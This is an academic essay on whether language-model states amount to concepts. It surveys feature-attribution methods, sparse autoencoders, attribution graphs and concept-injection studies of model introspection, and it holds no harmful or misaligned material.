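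In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory adds the condition that some operation in the network must act on the relations between states. Attention heads, the components of a language model that compare one word's state with another's, do this by multiplying pairs of states together. Older recurrent networks compress everything into one running summary and have no such operation, so on Mallory's view the relations between their states represent nothing, even if they closely match the world.

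Mallory also now accepts that two different internal states may stand for the same thing. A network could have two states that respond to exactly the same figures, triangles, while its attention heads relate one to its states for corners and angles and the other to its states for sides and lengths. This is the kind of internal difference Fodor needs, with two symbols for one class of figures, and interventions could reveal it. If altering the state for corners disturbed one of the two directly and the other only through geometric inference, there would be a reason to call the first TRIANGLE and the second TRILATERAL.

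But that reason depends on the labels "corner" and "side" being right, and a probe for corners has the same problem as a probe for triangles. Figures with curved edges or gaps would help to separate corners from sides, so the regress may be short. Language models add a further complication because they are trained on words. English speakers write "trilateral" mostly about talks between three governments, so a model will almost certainly have different states for "triangle" and "trilateral", whether or not either state is connected to a shape.

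## What feature attribution shows

A probe can find only a property that a researcher already has in mind. Feature attribution starts from a network's output, such as the classification of an animal as a dog, and divides the credit for it among the inputs or among features inside the network. If a network receives both pictures and sound, and nearly all the credit goes to the sound, it may be sorting animals by BARKER rather than DOG.

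### Dividing credit among inputs

The gradient is the rate at which a network's output changes as an input changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains why using it to assign credit to inputs can mislead. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 if the input had been 0.

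Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of anything to respond to, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to x and adds up the gradients along the way. The credit for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

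Take F = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. On the way from the baseline (0, 0), the inputs are 2α and 3α, so

IG₁ = 2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 2 × 1.5 = 3,
IG₂ = 3 × ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3 × 1 = 3.

From the baseline (2, 0), x₁ doesn't change, so it gets no credit. x₂ rises from 0 to 3 with x₁ fixed at 2, so it gets 3 × 2 = 6. The network is the same for both baselines, and its output is 0 at each. The credits differ because those from (2, 0) measure what x₂ adds once x₁ is in place, while those from the other baseline measure what the two inputs add together.

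Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal, which favours (0, 0) here. But even a black image isn't neutral for every purpose. A black pixel matches it exactly and gets no credit, even if the network recognises black Labradors by their coats. Methods can also give different results with the same baseline. The popular method SHAP builds on an older method from economics that switches the inputs on one at a time and averages each one's effect over every possible order. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs. At (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the averaging method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) classifies the dozens of available methods by hidden choices of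 this sort.

### The horse and the copyright notice

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports attribution's most famous success. It compares two image classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One is a deep neural network, and the other is an older type of system that summarises small patches of an image statistically. They scored almost equally well on horses, with 81.60 out of 100 for the network and 80.45 for the older system.

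The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a classifier's output score backwards, step by step, to the pixels. The method attributed the network's score to the horse and rider, but the older system's score mostly to the bottom left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright notice there, which researchers had overlooked during years of using the collection.

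To check, the team edited the notice out of a horse photograph, and the older system no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car, the system labelled the car a horse. It also used the hurdles at riding events as a sign of horses and water as a sign of boats, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane. It therefore identified horses correctly by using several unrelated criteria, some of which had nothing to do with horses.

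The paper's title refers to Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been reading the questioner's posture. Pfungst discovered this by changing the situation. Similarly, the map of credit suggested where to look, but cutting and pasting the copyright notice established that the system relied on it.

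A later experiment suggests that the map alone would have been weak evidence. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the pictures, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Only the networks trained on the first version came to depend on the watermark. Their score, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative.

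Five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from the horse study, nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three versions. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much credit that area received, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps seem to respond mainly to the watermark's sharp edges.

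### Maps of a network that knows nothing

If an attribution map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. Once every layer had been replaced, the network's predictions were no better than chance.

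Maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM barely changed when layers of the network were randomised. They still outlined the bird in a photograph, much as a simple edge detector does without any training. Maps from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM did change. Integrated gradients maps still looked like the bird, but once the top layers were random, their ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive no longer correlated with the original one. In another test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and some of the resulting maps still looked plausible.

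*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result depends on the pictures. When a photograph contains a single bird, even a poor method will tend to highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The paper instead used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. The original test still shows that a map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network, and a user with one photograph can't tell when that has happened. But it doesn't prove that the method always ignores the network.

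Attribution is less reliable at revealing unsuspected problems than the horse study might suggest. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks to rely on artificial clues planted in the data. Attribution was ineffective when users didn't know what clue to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. It also sometimes wrongly indicated that a network relied on a clue.

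### What credit cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a method is complete and linear, one cannot safely infer from an input's positive credit that increasing the input would raise the output. A linear method gives each input credit only for its own function when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

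Two models with a single input x illustrate the problem. Model A outputs x. Model B's output climbs from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as x reaches 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness gives the input a credit of 1 in each model. But at x = 1, increasing x slightly raises A's output and lowers B's, a difference the credit doesn't show.

The theorem generalises this to cases where the possible models include ones built from straight-line pieces, as neural networks can be, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest. In these cases, no rule for inferring a model's local behaviour from such credits can guarantee better results than guessing. For every behaviour a user might want to detect, some model with that behaviour and some model without it receive the same credit.

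A guarantee covers the worst case, and attribution might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight datasets and tested whether the credits predicted the effect of raising or lowering an input. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The reliable alternative is to change the input and rerun the model many times. For models whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in any of ten watermark pixels shifts the output by more than 1%.

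Simple models don't have this problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods with these properties give roughly the gradient multiplied by the input for smooth enough models, and exactly that for linear ones. Both describe model A well.

Feature attribution is also difficult when inputs tend to occur together. Suppose nearly every dog in the training pictures wears a collar and is on a lead. One network may rely on the collar, and another, trained from a different random start, on the lead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be true to each network, stay the same when the network is retrained, and avoid ties. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from a single network which clue matters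 in general, but we should expect it if the networks sort by different criteria, as a person with the concept DOG and a person with the concept BARKER do.

### Dividing credit among internal features

Integrated gradients gives input features the same credit in two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue because they think credit shouldn't depend on how a network is built. But it means the method can't distinguish two networks that differ as Davies's machines did, with one storing every answer separately and the other using shared components. Distinguishing them requires attributing outputs to components inside the networks.

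Individual numbers in an activation are poor candidates for credit, because each may help to encode many properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In its basic form, it gives each direction dᵢ a strength fᵢ that can't be negative, and rebuilds the activation h as ĥ = Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

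Σⱼ (hⱼ − ĥⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises using many directions or large strengths, and λ determines how much that matters. In the invented three-number layer from earlier, an autoencoder with four directions could rebuild every activation exactly:

| Picture | Activation | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
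|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | (3, 4, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Husky | (5, 2.5, 2) | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat | (4, −3, 2) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Horse | (−4, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

This autoencoder received no labels, so a researcher guesses what each feature stands for by looking at which pictures activate it. The feature in the first column of strengths seems to stand for *dog*.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden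 Gate Bridge." So the feature affects what the model does. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

An attribution graph uses internal features to trace a path from a prompt to an answer. Researchers replace some of a model's layers with a relative of the autoencoder that imitates what those layers compute. For a single prompt, they also fix the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. One feature's direct contribution to another is then its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Zero strength is a natural baseline because it means the feature is absent. However, each graph describes only one prompt.

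In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their attribution graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention matters because the graph describes a substitute model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku itself might have worked differently. The team reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

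### Whether the features belong to the network

Critics suspect that some features reflect the autoencoder's training more than the network's. The invented layer shows how this could happen. The husky's strengths add up to 5 + 2.5 + 2 = 9.5. If the autoencoder had a direction pointing straight at the husky's activation, it could rebuild that activation using a single strength of about 5.9. A larger autoencoder can therefore reduce its penalty by giving huskies their own feature. The *dog* feature then stops activating for huskies, even though the network hasn't changed.

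Researchers call this absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists it among the failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that differ from one training run to the next. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two large autoencoders, trained on the same layer of the same language model from different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features. In something like the randomisation test, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders produced about equally interpretable features from trained language models and from models with random weights. A random model still passes on information about which words it received, so a feature for a particular word may not reflect anything the model learned.

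Even with a settled list of features, it is difficult to divide credit among them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the credit given to 116 features with the effects of altering them. The credit correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (about 0.26 to 0.28) and didn't reliably predict their direction.

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true set of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of an animal, and researchers may likewise choose whichever features best serve their purpose. That seems right for steering a model, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a network has DOG or only POODLE and HUSKY, since those would be different concepts. The answer needn't depend on the choice of autoencoder, though. The husky's activation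 still scores 5 along (0.6, 0.8, 0) even if the autoencoder's *dog* feature is inactive, and a researcher can test whether later layers use that score for both huskies and poodles. If they do, the network treats the two breeds as having something in common, whichever features the autoencoder produces.

### From responding to treating as evidence

Even a perfect attribution method could not show whether a system treats something as evidence or merely responds to it, a distinction Fodor draws. For the kennel door that opens at the sound of barking, the method would correctly attribute the opening entirely to the barking, but the door does not treat barking as evidence of a dog.

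One difference is that new information can weaken evidence. Someone who takes a collar as a sign that an animal is a dog will give it less weight on learning that a farmer puts collars on tame foxes. Attribution scores don't show this kind of dependence. Let c be 1 if the animal wears a collar, let r be 1 if a caption says that only dogs there wear collars, and let the network's *dog* score be c × r. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the collar and the caption half the credit each, even though the caption only indicates how strongly a collar suggests a dog. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. A researcher would have to vary the collar and the caption separately to discover that the collar affects the score only when the caption is present.

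A door with two sensors could also pass that test, so passing it isn't enough. The evidence would be stronger if the network also discounted the collar for reasons that training had never paired with collars, such as a remark that the photographer likes practical jokes. Evidence that collars, barks and vets' reports all acted through one internal state would also help, if that state affected other conclusions, such as whether the animal needs a lead. Such a system would be adjusting the weight of each clue according to what the clue indicates.

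The Dallas example suggests how to look for this in a language model. There is also a Dallas in Oregon, so if the prompt included the fact that the speaker lived there, the link from "Dallas" to the Texas features should weaken and the answer should change to Salem. A graph could show whether the model reached Salem through features for Oregon or through a memorised pairing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would accept that such a model implicitly takes "Dallas" to support a conclusion about a state, provided the step follows a rule built into its architecture. None of this requires the model to notice its own features.

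The experiment wouldn't fully answer Fodor, though. Unless the features in the middle represent Texas, it wouldn't show that the model treats "Dallas" as evidence about Texas, so a researcher can't first establish that sensitivity and then use it to explain the representation. At best, the researcher would find that a single structure both represents Texas and makes the model sensitive to evidence about it.

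## Whether language models can report their own representations

Othello-GPT can't describe its representation of the board because it can only output moves. A large language model can answer questions about itself. But it learned to write from text in which people describe their own minds, so it would give plausible answers even if they had nothing to do with its internal states.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the team asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) lists misdescribing calculations among the ways models are wrong about themselves,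 along with claiming knowledge they lack.

People make similar mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments, described by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain themselves by drawing on common beliefs about cause and effect rather than by looking inward.

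The shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen a pair, but they knew which pair they had chosen, and their mistake doesn't show that they lacked the concept STOCKING. Haiku's account of its arithmetic fails in the same way. This failure suggests that the model has no grasp of how it reaches its sums, but it might still be able to notice and report what it is representing.

### Planting a state and asking about it

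Concept injection lets researchers compare a model's report with a state that they put there themselves. They first find the activation pattern v that goes with a concept, usually by recording a layer's activation when the model reads about the concept and subtracting the average for other words. They then add this pattern to the activation h of a running model:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the change. Shifting the cat's activation in the invented three-number layer until it scored like a dog was an example of such a change. Later layers receive the new activation as if earlier layers had produced it, although the picture still shows a cat.

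Lindsey told several Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. For example, when Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

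For a report like this to show introspective awareness, Lindsey requires it to meet four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: what the model says about its state is true.
- *Grounding*: the report depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model only because training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
- *Internality*: the state affects the report from inside, and not through the model's earlier words. A model that keeps mentioning volcanoes could work out that something is wrong by rereading its own answers.
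- *Metacognitive representation*: the model internally registers a fact about its own state, and the report comes from that. The report can't just be the state turned into words.

Lindsey explains the last criterion with an imaginary case. Suppose researchers stimulate a model in a way that makes it likely to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because that is now the most likely word. The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model would have recognised nothing about itself until it finished the sentence. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows how well a model can name an injected concept this way. The evaluators wrote the start of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and the model filled in the word. The injected word was one model's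 top choice for 93 of 99 concepts and another's for 49 of 101.

Lindsey did not show directly that any model met the fourth criterion. The indirect evidence is that the models were first asked a yes-or-no question, which a tendency to say "love" doesn't answer. To say "yes" only when there has been an injection, a model must register something about its state, even if only that it is unusual.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is similarly suggestive. When Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, the model described it as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model described the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. A simple comparison between the word and those activations might be enough to produce this result, and Lindsey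 allows that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrow.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked whether these are one ability or two. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The results varied greatly with the injection layer.

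| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, lowest and highest layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the concept correctly, lowest and highest layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Claimed an injection when there was none | 0 of 30 trials | 0 of 50 trials |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

(Thirty trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent.)

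The most striking result is that, when they guessed wrong, both models fell back on words such as "apple" that were more concrete, more pleasant and, in Llama's case, more common than the injected ones. If the models could tell even roughly what researchers had injected, their mistakes should have resembled the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect *that* something is odd without access to *what* it is. On their view, a correct name comes later and by another route, because a model with extra "volcano" in its activations tends to talk about volcanoes.

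The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem because of how Lederman and Mahowald scored the answers. They told the grader, another language model, to accept any answer in the same area of meaning as the injected concept, such as "food" for a hamburger. Since near misses counted as correct, the guesses marked wrong were bound to be unrelated to the concept. Even with this lenient grading, neither model named the concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer.

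Three further experiments support their conclusion without relying on the wrong guesses. In one, they put the injected word in the model's own earlier reply, where it could serve as a hint. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its rate of detection by at most 11.4. In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, while mentions of the concept fell sharply when the injection was in the later layers. In the third, Qwen typically produced "apple" and other wrong guesses about 12 words into its answer, but correct names came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

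Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people register a real event in their own minds and then make up a story about its content.

### Whether the models just say yes

Injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". Lederman and Mahowald tested this with 20 questions to which the answer is no, such as "Are you a human?" Injection had almost no effect on the answers to most of them, though Qwen became much more likely to say it had a special interest in fruit. The results were more troubling for questions that resembled the original prompt. At one of the best layers for detection and the highest strength, Qwen answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

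The researchers also showed the models a conversation with another model and asked whether a thought had been injected into it. The models had no evidence either way, yet at many layers they said yes about as often as they did about themselves. At other layers the two rates differed, which an earlier version of the paper took as a sign that the models had direct access to their own states. The researchers lost confidence in that interpretation after they tried equally long prompts about the model itself and found that detection fell there too.

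Some of what looks like detection is therefore a readiness to agree with strange claims. But at the best layers, the models reported injections in themselves more often than they agreed with any of the false claims. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided yes-or-no questions, so a bias towards "yes" can't explain their results. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". Three small models averaged between 44% and 66% correct on trials with an injection, where guessing among the positions would give 10%.

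### Signals that fade before the answer

The low detection rates might also underestimate what the models register. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so any effect on the answer had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier text.

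When they simply asked the model, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a language model could draw on its earlier states and summarized Lindsey's results. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The document can't just have made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general, because the probability stayed below 1% without an injection.

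Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used a technique called the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation directly into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% at around layer 60 of 64, then dropped steeply in the final layers, so most of the signal was lost before the model answered.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced a mechanism of this kind in another model, Gemma3-27B. Without an injection, certain internal features, called gates, push the model towards answering "no". An injected pattern activates many earlier features, each of which weakly suppresses the gates. Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended mostly on different features in later layers, which fits Lederman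 and Mahowald's separation of the two abilities.

The gates appear to come largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The training also teaches models to refuse some requests. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore partly reflect what it has learned to say about itself.

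Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the claim that models have no access to what is injected. They gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its choice from a late layer. In the best case, the choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The model identified PROGRAMMING nearly every time, but never CATS or BREAD. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist and sway a choice without the model recognising them as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The choice carried the most information about the concept under prompts where the model detected injections no better than chance.

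Detection is content-agnostic in the sense that it doesn't identify the injected concept, but the concept does affect how likely the model is to notice the injection. In Gemma, the detection rate was 97% for TREES and 0% for MONUMENTS. When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns of the same size as their concepts, the models did worse than chance at detecting them.

These percentages vary with the prompt and the model, so none is a fixed measure of how much access a model has. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got their best accuracy, 84%, by adding meaningless filler text and asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model might answer that question from the concept itself, without noticing anything about its own state. The document that had helped Qwen so much reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

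### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect injections but doubt that this amounts to introspection. For that, they require the model to have privileged access, so that its report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and to use a representation *of* those states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size would be accurate and have privileged access, but it wouldn't represent its activations as its own states.

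Some apparent successes fail the first condition. In an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input did just as well. When they chose labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common answer.

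Concept injection meets the first condition, since the input stays the same. To test what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they injected no concept and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish injection from prompt manipulation.

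This is good evidence that the models' reports don't track injections as such, but weaker evidence that the models aren't monitoring themselves. A person may notice an intrusive thought without knowing whether it came from a drug or a song on the radio, and Singh and colleagues agree that a system could genuinely monitor its states without identifying their source. Zou and colleagues go further and deny that anomaly detection is an alternative to introspection. They argue that, by Lindsey's criteria, detecting an internal change is introspective if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words.

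The two sides disagree about how much "introspection" requires, and the weaker sense also matters to the question about concepts. A system that detects that its own processing is unusual, and acts on that, is monitoring itself in a minimal way, which is more than anyone has shown for Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons. But this monitoring has little to do with any particular concept, because a model that outputs "apple" when the injected concept was VOLCANO isn't monitoring its representation of volcanoes *as* a representation of volcanoes.

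Researchers have also looked for privileged access without injecting anything, with mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, apparently using information that its behaviour alone didn't reveal. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks, but neither universal nor reliable.

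### States that models carry but do not report

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could read from a model with what the model could report. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. Early in training, a linear probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of the main training, before the model had been trained as an assistant, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

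The network therefore contained the information long before it could report it. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. An injection leaves a trace that almost any network of this design will pass along, so a model can learn to detect that trace without any wider view of its own workings. The trained model's success was also fragile, as its accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers made the injection six layers later.

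*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a state that a model hardly reports. The researchers injected a pattern associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour, and they could still decode the pattern at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from a single excess of 2.2 percentage points. If this state represents pain at all, it is a nearly ideal example of a non-reflective representation.

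However, injected states are artificial, and most of the models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues examined states that arise naturally in more capable models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in a layer's activation that would most raise the model's tendency to say that word, at that point or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They call the patterns built from a few of these directions the J-space. They then divided the model's pattern for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

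The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's pattern, but it affected the model's reports far more than the rest did. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space part for that of another sport put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

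In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced its J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This shows that the model's answers about the language depended on the J-space pattern, while a separate, correct representation of the language guided its writing.

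The model also keeps track of how long its lines are. When it continued a text with regular line breaks, it put the breaks in about the right place, though no number appeared in the J-space and swapping numbers there made no difference. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed its answer to 65. So a model can use information without making it available for report, and can sometimes make it available when asked.

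Even the reportable part offers less reflective access than its name suggests. A model can say "This passage is in Spanish" without noticing anything about itself, because the sentence is about the passage, just as "That's a dog" is about the dog. Naming the sport it was thinking of comes closer to a remark about its own state, but the model could do that the same way Lindsey's imaginary model says "love".

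These models use representations that they can't report, or can report only in part. It doesn't follow that access is unnecessary for having a concept. Someone who thinks access is necessary can say that the model's concept SPANISH belongs with the J-space, and that whatever keeps the model writing Spanish is only a skill. Someone who thinks that availability to inference is what matters could say the same, because the J-space supports both reports and reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all together. When the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps.

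Access and general inference go together here, which is the same pattern that puzzled Stich in people. To separate the two, researchers would need to find a representation that the model uses in reasoning of all kinds but can't report. Gurnee and colleagues came close to looking for one. They took concepts that the model used as unspoken steps in its reasoning, such as SPIDER in a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and swapped only the part of each concept's representation that the model couldn't report. This changed the answer in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when they also stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. The search was incomplete because their method finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. It would miss concepts with no word of their own, which are the kind a model might reason with but be unable to report.

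## Arguments over whether network states are concepts

A language model can use SPIDER as an unspoken step in its reasoning, and researchers can change its answer by swapping that step for another. Few philosophers conclude outright from such results that the model has the concept SPIDER. Most defend a more cautious claim, such as that it has representations, tacit knowledge or a kind of understanding, and they disagree about how much more it would need to have a concept.

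### Ruling out the look-up table

Yetman makes one of the most cautious cases. If a language model were just an enormous look-up table, like the machine that stored nine sentences with their pictures, there would be little reason to think it represented anything. Yetman therefore looks for tasks that a table built from the training text couldn't solve.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether the language model GPT-3 could name colours from their codes. Each code has three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so (255, 165, 0) is orange. They gave the model 60 pairs of codes and names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time.

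The model might have memorised such pairs from the web, so the experimenters also rotated the whole colour space, which gave each code the wrong name but kept the relations between colours. The model still scored 36%, compared with 13% when the experimenters shuffled the pairs at random. It seems to have used these relations, which memorised pairs wouldn't provide.

Yetman doesn't think success alone proves that a system has representations. Suppose Maha is driving home along a memorised route when she is unexpectedly asked to collect her children from school, and she gets home with them. She may have a map in her head, but she may also have tried every street in turn, or followed a rule that happened to work, such as taking every second right turn. To find out, one would have to look for an internal state that carries information about the streets and guides her driving. Even when researchers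 find such a state in a model, Yetman leaves open whether it is a concept, and whether it is about the world or only about text.

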